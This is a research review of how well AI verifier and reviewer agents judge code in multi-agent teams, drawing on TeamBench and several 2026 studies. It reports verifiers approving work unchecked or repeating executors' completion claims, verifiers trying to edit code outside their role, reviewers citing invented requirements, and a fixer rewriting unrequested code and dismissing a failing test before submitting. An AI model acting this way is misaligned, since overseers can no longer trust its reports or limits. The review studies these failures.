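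GPT-5.4 Mini was clearly the best at telling good work from bad. Gemini accepted 77% of the failing work and 81% of the passing work, so its approval was almost no evidence of quality. More than half of each model's approvals were wrong. This was true even of GPT-5.4 Mini, which was stricter, because only 22% of the work it judged was good, compared with 43% for Gemini.

Rejections were much more reliable. Of the 414 fail verdicts, 394 were right, although only 26 of Gemini's 42 were. Overall, the verifiers agreed with the grader 62.7% of the time. A verifier that rejected everything would have been useless, but it would have agreed 71.8% of the time because most of the work was bad.

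The 95% confidence interval for the false-accept rate, 45.9% to 52.9%, is probably too narrow because it assumes that the verdicts are independent. They all come from the same 25 tasks, and one misleading task could produce dozens of similar mistakes. All three verifiers are their companies' smaller models, so larger or newer ones may do better.

### Runs without a verdict

The experiment had 2,025 runs, and 942 of them ended without a valid attestation. Kim and colleagues attribute this to harness errors, timeouts and verifier turns that never finished.

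Each model was the verifier in 675 runs, but GPT-5.4 Mini gave a usable verdict in 553 of them, Haiku in 331 and Gemini in 199. GPT-5.4 Mini, the most accurate verifier, therefore supplied about half of the usable verdicts. If the three models were weighted equally, the average false-accept rate would be about 58%.

Counting the 942 missing verdicts as fails lowers the rate to 22.3%, or 384 of 1,720. This favors the verifiers by crediting them with 942 correct rejections they never made, although Kim and colleagues call it the conservative estimate.

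The calculation also assumes that all 942 submissions were bad. Judging by the pass rates of the 27 teams, roughly 50 submissions passed the grader, but excluding them would raise the figure only to about 23%.

Which rate is more useful depends on the pipeline. If the pipeline blocks every submission without an explicit pass, roughly 22% of bad submissions get through. The 49.4% rate is better for deciding how far to trust a verdict. Kim and colleagues also give a third rate, 66.5%, which counts missing verdicts as verifier failures along with the 404 wrong verdicts. It therefore includes timeouts and harness errors that the verifier may not have caused.

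### Approval without checking

Kim and colleagues inspected the 384 false accepts and found three recurring faults. Some verifiers approved the work, sometimes in a single line, without looking at the executor's evidence. Haiku did this most often. Others repeated the executor's claim that the work was complete without checking the work against the requirements, which was Gemini's most common fault. Still others tried to edit the code instead of judging it. Kim and colleagues do not report how many cases fall under each fault.

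In the first two faults, the verifier had the specification, code and logs but did not use them properly. Being able to run tests might not help a verifier that doesn't open the test log. The 49.4% therefore includes both errors from careless reading and cases that no reader could have decided from the files, and the published counts don't separate the two.

### How far the grader can be trusted

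To see how much faulty graders affected the result, Kim and colleagues recalculated the false-accept rate using only tasks that had passed their audit and got 38.7%. The audit included the checks with known solutions and planted faults, and it also required the leaderboard models' pass rates on a task to differ by at least ten percentage points.

The false accept rate may be lower after the audit (38.7%, compared with 49.4% on the full set) because some of the false accepts in the full set were good work that a faulty grader had rejected. But the audit also removed tasks that no agent had solved. Some of these may just be very hard, and approving attempts at them would be a real error. The difference therefore can't be attributed to faulty graders alone.

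For each of the 58 tasks with a known solution, that solution was an earlier agent run that had passed the grader. This proves that it is possible to pass the grader, but not that passing work is correct.

Kim and colleagues also asked the same three models to judge 285 runs as pass or fail. In the first version of this audit, the models saw the specification, a summary of the workspace, the verifier's attestation and the grader's verdict. Their agreement with one another was 0.74 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When Kim and colleagues repeated the audit on the same runs with the grader's verdict hidden, agreement fell to 0.07.

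| | Passed, grader's verdict shown | Passed, grader's verdict hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.0% | 10.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 13.7% | 9.5% |
| Grader | 14.4% | 14.4% |

The models had mostly been following the grader, so Kim and colleagues use neither version as validation. The audit doesn't independently confirm the grader, but it also doesn't show that the grader is wrong, because the judges disagreed with one another and saw only a summary of the workspace.

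With the verdict hidden, Haiku and GPT-5.4 Mini agreed with the grader on 82% and 83% of the runs. A judge that failed every run would have agreed more often, on 85.6%.

The audit also suggests that a model's leniency depends on its situation. Haiku passed 11% of the runs as a judge but 72% of the work it assessed as a verifier. GPT-5.4 Mini passed 10% and 50%, respectively. The comparison is loose because the runs and the material differed, but the gap is large. One possible cause is that verifiers read the executor's messages, which usually state that the work is finished. The judges' readiness to follow a visible verdict supports this explanation.

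### Damage that the error rates leave out

TeamBench calculates its error rates by comparing the recorded verdict with the finished workspace, so they don't show what the work was like before the verifier asked for changes.

Suppose the executor's first version of the upload program is correct, but the verifier misreads the specification, rejects the program and asks for it to retry after every error. The executor complies, so the program now keeps resending files that the server has rejected as invalid. The verifier then records a pass. This run counts as a false accept in the error rates. The earlier wrongful rejection does not count as a false reject, because the rates consider only the final verdict, and by then the program was wrong.

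If the verifier had rejected the damaged version too, the run would have counted as a correct rejection. A wrongful rejection counts toward the false-reject rate only if the work still passes the grader at the end and the recorded verdict is still a fail. TeamBench's 6.6% could therefore mean that verifiers seldom reject good work, or that executors often changed good work after a rejection.

Kim and colleagues describe one such intervention on a bug in the web framework Django. The verifier read a patch that would have raised the score and asked for an unnecessary safeguard. The executor overcorrected and broke an existing test.

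The rates also hide benefits, because a run in which the verifier gets a wrong first version fixed counts as an ordinary correct approval. They don't show any change in work that fails both before and after the review, such as the fall from 0.9 to 0.8 in the original upload example. To measure these effects, the harness would have to save the workspace at every verdict and grade each copy. Without those copies, a low false-reject rate is not evidence that the verifier did no harm.

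### Correct code that reviewers reject

The problem disappears if nobody can change the code after the verdict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested five models this way on more than 700 short programming tasks from three benchmarks. Each task had a correct solution and a faulty one. The models read the requirement and one solution, without running anything, and said whether the code met the requirement.

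Jin and Chen used three prompts. The first asked only for a verdict, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for a corrected version as well if the verdict was no. The table gives the error rates on HumanEval, a set of short Python functions, for the first and third prompts.

| Model | False accepts, verdict only | False rejects, verdict only | False accepts, with explanation and fix | False rejects, with explanation and fix |
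|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% | 26.2% | 0.0% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% | 25.6% | 5.5% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% | 26.2% | 0.6% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% | 57.3% | 6.1% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 6.7% | 35.9% | 4.9% | 48.8% |

The models rarely accepted faulty code but rejected at least a quarter of the correct solutions, which is the reverse of the TeamBench pattern. Asking for an explanation and a fix made every model stricter on this benchmark. Asking for only an explanation made GPT-4o much stricter but made Mistral more lenient on HumanEval.

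A TeamBench verifier must also send feedback with a fail verdict, so the reasons for false rejects matter. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 false rejects by reason. In 48% of them, verifiers claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an example to support the claim. They cited a requirement that the task did not contain in 14%, alleged a boundary error (such as a loop that stops one step too early) in 13%, and misread the specification in 12%. An executor that can't see the specification can't easily tell when a requirement has been invented.

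A verifier can be right to reject code but wrong about the kind of bug it contains. When the models correctly rejected faulty HumanEval code under the third prompt, they nearly always described the symptom correctly, but they named the right type of bug in only 44% to 65% of cases, according to GPT-4o, which scored the explanations.

Several differences could explain why these reviewers were so much stricter than TeamBench's. They saw a single function, with no test log and no report of success from another agent. Half of the solutions were deliberately faulty. Some of the models are old and others small. Some of the benchmarks' short task descriptions also allow more than one reasonable reading, so a few "false" rejections may be defensible. Alternatively, TeamBench's verifiers may also have rejected a good deal of correct work, which then changed before the final count. The published figures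 aren't enough to decide between these explanations.

Jin and Chen also tried a partial remedy that requires running code. When a model rejected a solution and proposed a fix, they ran both versions. They overturned the rejection if the original passed the tests and the fix either behaved the same or broke something. On HumanEval, this cut the average false-reject rate from 54.8% to 16.3%, while false accepts rose slightly for most models. But the tests included the benchmark's own, which correct solutions were certain to pass. The improvement would probably be smaller on a project without such reliable tests.

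### Pressing a reviewer to find more

Asking reviewers to be more thorough has a similar drawback in larger projects. For *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) collected 174 proposed code changes from open-source projects, each of which had introduced a bug that developers later fixed. They gave the changes to two kinds of reviewer. One read each change once, while the other reread its own review and looked for bugs it had missed. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the comments into those that identified the known bug, other valid suggestions, and noise (comments that were wrong, irrelevant or trivial).

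| Reviewer | Known bugs found | Comments that were noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one reading | 27.0% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.2, repeated search | 32.8% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, one reading | 18.4% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, repeated search | 27.6% | 52.3% |

With GPT-5.2, the repeated search found ten more of the 174 bugs. The published percentages imply that noise also rose, from about 1.2 to about 2.2 comments per change. With the smaller model, noise rose from about 1.3 to 4.5 comments per change.

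A person can easily ignore a bad comment, but an executor told to address every comment will act on it. The comments in Pereira and colleagues' study led to no edits, so the experiment measures how much bad advice was given but not how much damage it would do.

These figures aren't verdict error rates either, because the reviewers never said pass or fail. Every change contained a bug, so the false-reject rate can't be measured, and a reviewer that missed the known bug might still have objected to the change for another reason. The bugs were also hard to find, since each had got past the project's own review. Finding a third of them is respectable, but a verifier that misses the other two-thirds can't be the only check before release.

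### What training and exploration add

In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier to judge bug fixes without running them. It first writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect and what else it might break. A separate agent investigates each question by searching the project's files with read-only commands. The verifier then reads the answers and scores the fix.

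The verifier started as Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and was trained on about 3,700 bug reports with real test results. A larger model assessed candidate fixes, and only the examples in which its verdict matched the tests were kept. Training therefore depended on running code, even though the finished verifier doesn't run any.

Dockerless was tested on 776 fixes, half of them correct. The results are given as AUC, the percentage chance that a verifier rates a randomly chosen correct fix above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50, and a perfect verifier gets 100. Dockerless got 81.0 on SWE-bench Verified and 72.1 on a set of bugs in several programming languages. The best untrained models got 75.9 and 63.9, and the best of the older trained verifiers got 66.7 and 62.9.

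Averaging the share of good work accepted and the share of bad work rejected puts bare pass-or-fail verdicts on the same scale. Scored this way, TeamBench's verifiers get 72 overall. Gemini scores 52, Haiku 70 and GPT-5.4 Mini 80, which is almost the same as Dockerless on SWE-bench Verified. The tasks are too different to rank Dockerless against these verifiers, but it does not appear to be far more accurate than all of them.

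Dockerless also received a reference fix, known to be correct, along with the fix it was judging, as did the untrained models in the comparison. This is an important advantage over a TeamBench verifier, which has only the specification. With a reference, the verifier's task is largely to decide whether two fixes do the same thing. In one example, a correct fix to the plotting library Matplotlib was written quite differently from the reference. An older trained verifier scored it 0.035 out of 1, while Dockerless traced the affected code and scored it 0.996.

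It probably also helped that Dockerless was judging fixes to reported bugs, the kind of problem it had trained on. Many TeamBench tasks contain constraints or traps that general knowledge of bug fixes wouldn't reveal.

Exploring the files contributed relatively little. The trained verifier scored 78.3 on SWE-bench Verified with no questions and 81.0 with four. Six or eight questions did slightly worse than four. Zeng and colleagues don't report a score for the same model before training, so the size of the training effect is unknown.

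The main purpose was to train coding agents, and the verifier worked nearly as well for this as real tests. An agent trained on its scores solved 62.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62.4% for one trained on test results. Training can probably tolerate many wrong scores because each has little influence, but a wrong verdict on a single release has no other verdicts to offset it.

### Whether tool output improves the judgement

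The most direct test of how being unable to run code affects a verifier would give the same verifier the same work with and without the results of running it. *SWE-Verifier* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison, but for only one decision, in which the verifier was choosing an agent's next action instead of judging finished work.

The agent was fixing a function that decides whether a web address points to a Git or a Mercurial repository, two systems for storing code. It had five possible next steps. A verifier that saw only the proposed steps chose an edit that fixed the reported addresses but still treated unrecognisable ones as Git. A second verifier, which also saw the output of each step, chose an edit that handled unrecognisable addresses properly but rejected valid GitHub addresses. A third saw the output and wrote a checklist before scoring the options.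 It chose to rerun the reported examples before editing anything, which Zou and colleagues considered correct.

This case is weak evidence that output doesn't help. Both edits were made with commands that overwrote a file, which normally print nothing, so the output could not show how the new code behaved. The supposedly correct choice is also debatable, because the agent had already run those examples and reproduced the bug. In its notes, the third verifier nevertheless treated it as unclear whether a fix was still needed.

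Zou and colleagues' larger experiments show that more frequent checking isn't necessarily better. They trained a small model to score an agent's proposed action before it ran, and to compare alternatives when the score was low. On SWE-bench Verified, the best version of this verifier raised the share of tasks solved from 75.5% to 77.2% while comparing alternatives at 3.4% of steps. That gain is only slightly larger than the variation between runs. On a subset of 202 tasks, the agent solved 68.5% without a verifier, 72.3% when another version stepped in at about 0.5% of steps, and 67.2% when that version stepped in at every step.

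In each of four examined attempts to fix a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, the agent found a working repair that passed its local checks. In two of them, it then reverted or left out a generated file that the repair needed, and the submitted fix failed. A verifier that relied on the earlier test results would have approved all four and been wrong about two. Comparing the submitted files with the tested ones could have exposed the error.

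## What happens to scores when the verifier is removed

The direct way to measure what a verifier contributes is to run the same tasks without one. Kim and colleagues did this in an experiment with five conditions.

| Condition | Agents | Who reads the full specification | Who signs off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | One agent with every permission | The agent | The agent |
| Restricted | One agent that can edit and run code | Nobody | Nobody |
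| Full team | Planner, executor and verifier | Planner and verifier | Verifier |
| No Plan | Executor and verifier | Verifier | Verifier |
| No Evaluate | Planner and executor | Planner | Nobody |

The verification value is the full team's score minus the No Evaluate score. It is negative when the team does better without a verifier.

In the main ablation, Gemini 3 Flash filled every role on 155 tasks. Removing the verifier raised the mean partial score by 5.5 points on a 100-point scale, while removing the planner lowered it by 2.4. The full team scored about the same as a solo agent (0.5 points higher, p = 0.20). The team without a verifier must therefore have scored about six points higher than the solo agent, which makes it the best of these arrangements.

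Kim and colleagues give no confidence interval for the 5.5 points. They also report an average task-by-task difference of 5.8 points, which should equal the first figure if both come from the same runs. Their comparison of the full team with a solo agent on 31 tasks allows a rough estimate of the margin of error. Its 95% interval extended about 10 points either way. If the verifier comparison is equally noisy per task, its margin over 155 tasks would be about 4.5 points, and the effect would be only just distinguishable from zero.

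### Easy and hard tasks

To see where teams help, Kim and colleagues split the 155 tasks into fifths by the solo agent's score. On the hardest fifth, where the solo agent scored at most 0.22, the full team scored 15.7 points higher (95% interval 5.8 to 25.7). It scored 8.8 points higher on the next fifth and 6.8 to 10.1 points lower on each of the three easier fifths. Averaging the five differences gives about -0.3 points overall, while Kim and colleagues report +0.5, but both figures are close to zero.

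A team differs from a solo agent in much more than having a verifier. A solo agent reads the specification and writes the code itself, while a team's executor depends on what the planner passes on. Kim and colleagues traced the specification's critical terms through 792 runs on 15 tasks. On average, the planner's messages contained 79% of the terms, but only 24% appeared in the executor's commands and their output. The 24% figure understates what got through, since an executor can follow a requirement without repeating its wording. Even so, lost information could lower a team's score on tasks that a solo agent handles well.

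If the verifier lowered scores by 5.5 points on every task, it would account for about two-thirds of the average shortfall on the easier tasks. But Kim and colleagues do not publish the verification value by difficulty, so the loss could just as well be concentrated on the hard tasks.

Sorting tasks by solo score also exaggerates the pattern. Suppose a solo agent scores 0.4 on one attempt at a task and 0.8 on another, while the team always scores 0.6. If the recorded solo score is 0.4, the task counts as harder and the team appears to gain 20 points. If it is 0.8, the task counts as easier and the team appears to lose 20. This is regression to the mean, and it would produce gains on "hard" tasks and losses on "easy" ones even if teams and solo agents were equally good. The maximum score exaggerates the pattern further, because a team can gain at most 10 points on a task where the solo agent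 scored 0.9. TeamBench results vary a good deal between runs. In the experiment that mixed models from different companies, 28.9% of team-task pairings had different outcomes on different seeds, the numbers that set each task's details.

Kim and colleagues tried to rule out missing information as the explanation. They argued that if it were the cause, teams should gain most on tasks where knowing the specification matters most, which they measured as the Solo score minus the Restricted score. Instead, this measure had a correlation of -0.45 with the team's gain over the solo agent. But the test doesn't rule out missing information, because the solo score is added in one of these quantities and subtracted in the other, so random variation in it is enough to push the correlation below zero.

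A better test would sort the tasks using one set of solo runs and then compare the full team with the No Evaluate team within each group. That would isolate the verifier, and luck in the solo runs would no longer affect the comparison.

### Whether the verifier's edits do the damage

Kim and colleagues blame the verifier for the losses on easier tasks. They say the executor is often close to a passing solution on these tasks, and that "Verifier edits" then reduce the score by about 10 points.

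In an enforced team, the verifier can't directly undo correct work, because it can't write to the workspace. False accepts can't lower the score either. When a verifier approves bad work, it misses a chance to improve the work, but the grader receives the same files as it would have without a verifier.

The damage must therefore come from something the executor does. Most likely, the verifier asks for a change and the executor breaks something while making it, as happened with the Django patch. "Verifier edits" probably means edits that the verifier requested. The executor may also work differently when it expects a review, perhaps by stopping earlier. Grading the code just before the first verdict would distinguish the two explanations, because rework can't have caused any loss already present by then.

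Comparing prompt-only with enforced roles partly tests the literal reading. Agents in prompt-only teams share their tools, so a verifier can edit the code. Verifiers in these teams tried to do so 256 times, compared with 72 times in enforced teams. If such edits usually did serious damage, the prompt-only teams should have passed less often, but the two kinds of team passed about equally often, with no significant difference across 148 matched pairs of runs (p = 0.45).

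This is only weak evidence that the edits were harmless. Each pass rate has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and the edits may have repaired as much as they broke. The prompt-only agents also shared one message history, which may have helped them. To separate the effect of the shared history from that of enforced permissions, Kim and colleagues added a third group that had both. It passed 48.0% of its 102 valid runs, more than either of the other groups. But 48 of its 150 planned runs were lost, mainly to a usage limit on Gemini, and counting those as failures lowers the figure to 32.7%. All three groups had a verifier, so the study can't show whether having one helped.

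### Results that disagree

Other TeamBench results don't agree with the main ablation, or with one another.

| Runs | Measure | With verifier | Without verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main ablation: 155 tasks, Gemini 3 Flash | Partial score | | 5.5 points higher |
| Project website: 147 tasks, Gemini 3 Flash | Partial score | 0.592 | 0.592 |
| Leaderboard: 90 tasks, 13 models | Pass rate | 19.3% | 16.1% |
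| Leaderboard without Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | Pass rate | 17.7% | 18.3% |
| Heng's reanalysis: 28 tasks, six models | Pass rate | | 11 to 12 points lower |

The tie on the project website is the hardest result to reconcile with the main ablation, because both used the same model and nearly the same number of tasks. The eight extra tasks can't explain the difference. If the other 147 tasks were unchanged and tied on average, removing the verifier would have to raise the score by more than 100 points on each of the eight, which is impossible. Some of the runs, the grading or the original tasks must have changed between the two analyses.

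On the website, Kim and colleagues add that the team without a verifier did better on most tasks. If the averages still tie, the verifier must have lowered scores a little on many tasks and raised them a lot on a few. A developer whose tasks resemble those few would have good reason to keep it.

The leaderboard result depends heavily on two models. Without a verifier (the No Evaluate condition), Haiku's pass rate falls from 28.9% to 1.1%, and Sonnet's falls from 27.8% to 6.7%. Something probably went wrong in those runs. Lack of ability can't explain scores this low, because the same models pass 31.1% and 27.8% in the Restricted condition, where they have neither a planner nor the specification.

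Leaving them out reverses the result, but the difference is only 0.6 points. Four of the remaining models (gpt-oss-20b and three versions of Qwen 3) fail mainly because they make malformed tool calls or run out of context. If those four are also excluded, the averages are 27.0% with the verifier and 26.2% without. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model on the leaderboard, passes four more of the 90 tasks with a verifier, while GPT-5.4 passes six fewer. The leaderboard therefore gives little reason to expect a verifier to raise or lower scores in general.

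Heng's result is much more favourable to the verifier. He matched 164 combinations of model and task across all five conditions in TeamBench's released runs. Pass rates were 11 to 12 points lower without the verifier and 11 to 14 points lower without the planner. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance (p = 0.003 or lower). Heng calls the analysis descriptive, not causal, because the conditions also differ in how much computation the agents use.

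### A comparison without a planner

Two of the five conditions, Restricted and No Plan, allow another test of the verifier. In both, the agent doing the task works without the specification or a planner, and the main difference is that No Plan includes a verifier. That verifier has read the specification, so its feedback could give the executor requirements it would otherwise never learn.

Kim and colleagues made this comparison on hard tasks, but their aim was to test whether the planner helps by thinking the problem through in advance. Adding a verifier that knew the requirements made no measurable difference. Partial scores in the two conditions differed by only 0.6 points across 202 model-task pairs (p = 0.66).

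On the leaderboard, ten of the 13 models score lower with the verifier, two score higher and one is unchanged. On average, the models pass 20.6% of tasks without the verifier (the Restricted condition) and 14.9% with it (the No Plan condition). The gap remains when Haiku and Sonnet are excluded, with averages of 19.0% and 14.9%.

The leaderboard suggests that the conditions differ in more than their roles, which weakens these averages as evidence of harm. Solo agents, which can read the specification, pass only 15.9% of tasks on average, fewer than Restricted agents. GPT-5.4 passes 12.2% with the specification and 35.6% without it. Unnecessary detail may distract agents on some tasks, but a gap that large is more likely to come from the harness or the scoring. The same fault could affect the comparisons between conditions with and without a verifier.

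### What could explain the disagreement

The results may differ partly because Heng's uses the pass rate and the main ablation uses the mean partial score. Suppose a team without a verifier scores 0.9 on each of ten tasks, so its mean partial score is 0.9 and its pass rate is zero. With a verifier, it completes three of the tasks but falls to 0.7 on the other seven. Its pass rate rises to 30%, while its mean partial score falls to 0.79.

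The mixed-model experiment shows the two measures diverging in practice. The table averages the results of the nine teams that used each verifier.

| Verifier | Mean pass rate | Mean partial score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 19.3% | 0.596 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.4% | 0.529 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8% | 0.575 |

Teams with Haiku as verifier passed more often than teams with Gemini, but their average partial score was lower. The choice of measure can't be the whole explanation, because on the leaderboard Gemini 3 Flash also has a slightly higher pass rate without a verifier, 27.8% compared with 25.6%, a difference of two tasks.

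The choice of model probably matters more. The main ablation used only Gemini 3 Flash, which was the worst of these three at telling good work from bad and whose teams had the lowest pass rate. A better verifier might have lowered scores less or even raised them. Heng, by contrast, reports a single average for six models. If Haiku and Sonnet are among them and behaved as they do on the leaderboard, those two would account for about eight of the 11 to 12 points. A breakdown of the released runs by model could settle this and would be more useful than another average.

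The results also depend on which tasks are used. Kim and colleagues keep a 28-task subset for quick tests, probably the set that Heng reanalysed. On it, the full Gemini 3 Flash team scored 0.754 and the solo agent 0.704, a lead of five points. On the 155 tasks, the Gemini 3 Flash team had almost no lead. With only 28 tasks, a few large successes can change the average substantially.

Missing attestations could bias the main ablation in either direction. The tasks that Kim and colleagues wrote have a median of 10 grader checks, so one check is typically worth 10 points. As a verifier in the mixed-model experiment, Gemini 3 Flash left a usable attestation in only 199 of 675 runs. Suppose the attestation check counts towards the partial score, and Gemini was equally unreliable in the main ablation:

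- If the grader drops the check for teams without a verifier, the full team loses about seven points on average for missing files. That would be more than enough to explain the 5.5-point difference, with no harmful rework at all.
- If the grader keeps the check, the team without a verifier always fails it, because nobody is allowed to write the file. The full team passes it about 30% of the time, so the 5.5 points would understate the damage to the code by about three.

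Kim and colleagues do not explain which rule applies, so the 5.5 points may not measure only the damage from rework. Recalculating the partial scores without this check would remove the doubt.

With the default grader, Heng found that the full team passed 35.4% of runs and the solo agent 15.9%. When he counted runs that failed only the attestation check as passes, the figures were 36.0% and 31.1%, and the difference was no longer significant. Most of the team's apparent advantage came from solo runs that failed only because the attestation file was missing. The verifier's 11 to 12 point contribution may have survived the same correction, if that range reflects the two ways of counting, but Heng doesn't explain the range.

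Extra computation could explain why adding a verifier raises scores, but not why it lowers them. A full team makes extra model calls to review the work, and each repair round gives the executor another attempt. Kim and colleagues note that a team makes two to three times as many calls as a solo agent and that they had not finished a comparison with equal computation. Some of the improvement Heng found may therefore come from the second attempt, regardless of what the verifier wrote. A fair control would let the planner and executor recheck their own work with as many calls as the verifier and its repair rounds use.

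There is little evidence on whether more effort alone helps. On the 28-task subset, Kim and colleagues told a solo agent either to plan before coding or to work in two phases. Neither version beat the ordinary solo agent, although the computation was not matched to a team's. In Heng's TeamBench runs with gpt-6-sol, a solo agent with a matched budget averaged a partial score of 0.873, and an ordinary team averaged 0.820. He ran only three tasks and treats the solo agent as a reference point, not as part of the causal comparison.

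The published results don't show whether a read-only verifier raises or lowers scores on average. The verifier plausibly lowers them for Gemini 3 Flash, which seldom completed a verdict and judged poorly when it did. A verifier is unlikely to lower scores much in general, because the leaderboard averages are close once the suspect runs are removed. Without a breakdown by model, Heng's large gain is not evidence that verifiers usually help.

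### Checking the plan before any work is done

A verifier can also review the plan before the executor begins. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* using AgentCARD, their benchmark suite that measures how a team's accuracy and cost depend on the model in each role.

The verifier reads the task, the list of available tools and the planner's numbered steps. It checks whether the plan covers the whole request, whether the executor could carry out each step, and whether later steps use results that earlier ones produce. If it finds a specific defect, the planner revises the plan, at most twice. The verifier's instructions are to approve any plan that could plausibly work and not to object to style, because models asked to find fault tend to report problems that don't exist.

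The main test used MCP-Atlas, a set of tasks that require an agent to choose and call outside tools. MiniMax-M2.7 was always the executor, while GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 took turns as planner and verifier.

| Planner | Verifier | Accuracy without verifier | Accuracy with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | 69.9% | 83.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.1 | 69.9% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | 80.4% |
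| GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | 80.4% | 75.3% |

With this executor, GPT-5.4 is the better planner by about ten points. As a verifier, it greatly improved GLM's plans, while GLM made GPT-5.4's plans worse. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a verifier is worth adding only when it is better at planning than the planner.

That rule fits the largest gain and the loss, but it is too strict for the other results. GLM gained 4.6 points by checking its own plans, even though the planner and verifier were the same model and so equally good at planning. Jiang and colleagues call this gain marginal, and it may be, since the accuracies without a verifier have margins of two to three points. When MiniMax filled every role, adding the verifier raised accuracy from 68.5% to 72.4%, but in the same test with GPT-5.4, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 68.7%. Having a model check its own work seems to help sometimes, but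 not reliably.

They also report a gain on FinanceBench, a set of questions about financial documents. Adding Qwen3.5-27B as verifier between a MiniMax planner and a GLM executor raised accuracy from 53.3% to 62.7%. They present this as the same pattern, but they did not test Qwen as a planner with that executor, so it isn't clear that Qwen was the better planner. They did not test the verifier on their coding tasks.

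The rule would predict little benefit from the verifier in TeamBench's main ablation, because one model filled every role. But a plan verifier sees roughly what the planner saw, so it can help only through better judgement. A TeamBench verifier can compare the specification with the finished code, so it can notice a missed requirement even if it would not have made a better plan.

The consequences of a mistaken objection also differ. When a plan verifier is wrong, the planner rewrites a short list of steps before the executor has built anything, though the fall from 80.4% to 75.3% shows that such rewrites can still do harm. A mistaken objection from a TeamBench verifier leads the executor to change code that may already work, without being able to check the objection against the specification.

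## Experiments in which review comments changed finished code

To see how a review damages working code, someone has to follow one piece of work through the review and find the edit that broke it, because an average score doesn't show this. Kim and colleagues did this for two TeamBench tasks. The verifier's feedback did harm in one and probably helped in the other.

### An unnecessary guard and a broken build

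The harmful case is the Django bug described earlier. The verifier asked for an unnecessary guard, and the executor overcorrected and broke a test. The full team scored 0.25, the same as a solo agent, while the team without a verifier scored 0.33.

That difference is small, equal to one check if the grader has twelve. The scores also come from separate runs by two different teams, not from the same patch before and after the rework. Kim and colleagues suggest that the executor would have submitted the right answer if left alone, but 0.33 is far below a passing score.

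The specification for this task contains the full discussion of the bug, but the executor's brief describes only the symptom that users noticed. The executor therefore could not easily tell that the guard was unnecessary.

In the other task, the broken Python, Go and Node build, the three sets of tools expect different file layouts, and only the specification defines the correct one. An agent without the specification picked the wrong layout and scored 0.10. A solo agent with the specification spent most of its turns on the wrong part of the build and scored 0.45. The full team scored 1.00. The planner relayed the correct layout, the executor followed it, and the verifier rejected two attempts that broke the build.

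Kim and colleagues give no score for this task without a verifier, so the planner may account for most of the result. The executor could also run the build itself and might have noticed the failures unprompted.

The verifier could not run code in either task, but its objections were of different kinds. A project that doesn't build has plainly failed its task, and an accurate log will include the failure. The Django objection was about something that might go wrong, and the verifier could not have learned from any log that the guard was unnecessary.

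### Comments on code that already passed

*How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), by the AI company Imbue, reports a cleaner test, because Imbue scored each patch before and after the review. The pipeline had three stages that did not share a conversation. An implementer attempted a task, a reviewer commented on the patch, and a fixer agent edited the code in response to the comments. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from real software projects. Imbue first ran the implementer on 175 Python tasks, then chose smaller sets for the review experiments.

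Imbue used two reviewers, Claude Code Review and its own open-source Vet. Claude Code Review posts comments on GitHub. Imbue describes Vet as reading a code change alongside the coding agent's conversation history. Imbue doesn't say in the post whether either reviewer could run code. The fixer could run code, but it couldn't see the tests that determined the score.

The average score did not change significantly, and in more than 70% of trials the score stayed the same. Some of those trials still improved the code. In one, the reviewer noticed that a program repeated its set-up work whenever another part requested the version number. The fixer added the missing line, which no scoring test checked. In another task, the implementer's patch passed 22 of 23 tests, and the revised patches passed all 23 under all four combinations of fixer model and comment format.

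To isolate the damage that review can cause, Imbue had Vet review 15 patches that already passed every test. Vet raised issues on eight. Six were requests for more tests, and the other two were real faults or possible edge cases. After the fixer addressed the comments, one of the 15 patches was worse. The experiment shows that such damage happens, but the sample is too small to estimate precisely how often, since one regression in 15 is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 32%.

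A request for more tests led to a regression in the web browser qutebrowser. Claude Opus had correctly fixed the way the program reads colour values, and Vet asked for tests of percentages and boundary values. The fixer, the less capable Claude Sonnet, added them but also rewrote the rounding calculation, which nobody had asked it to change. It then ran the tests, and when one failed, it judged the failure unrelated to its changes and submitted the patch.

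Imbue calls this overreach. The review comment was reasonable, unlike the Django verifier's request, and the agent making the change could run code. The test run exposed the fault, but the agent misread the result.

The length of the comments also mattered. In one task, Opus had reorganised how Ansible, a tool for configuring servers, uses a Linux security library called SELinux. The patch passed 16 of 17 tests. Claude Code Review found a memory leak, a typing error and some unused code. When Sonnet was given only a summary of these comments, it fixed all three problems by changing four lines, and the patch still passed 16 tests. When it was given the full comments, which analysed each problem at length, it changed 113 lines across eight files, and the patch then passed only 8 tests.

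All nine tests of the new behaviour failed after the larger rewrite. Judging by the counts, all eight older tests passed, including one that had failed before. The fixer seems to have repaired an old fault while breaking the change the task required.

Across 64 trials on 16 tasks, Imbue counted the lines that each fixer changed.

| Fixer | Comments | Average lines changed | Most lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
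| Opus | Full | 11 | 58 |
| Opus | Summary | 9 | 52 |
| Sonnet | Full | 46 | 343 |
| Sonnet | Summary | 19 | 160 |

Longer comments more than doubled the size of Sonnet's edits but hardly changed the size of Opus's. A large edit gives the fixer more chances to break something, though it isn't necessarily bad.

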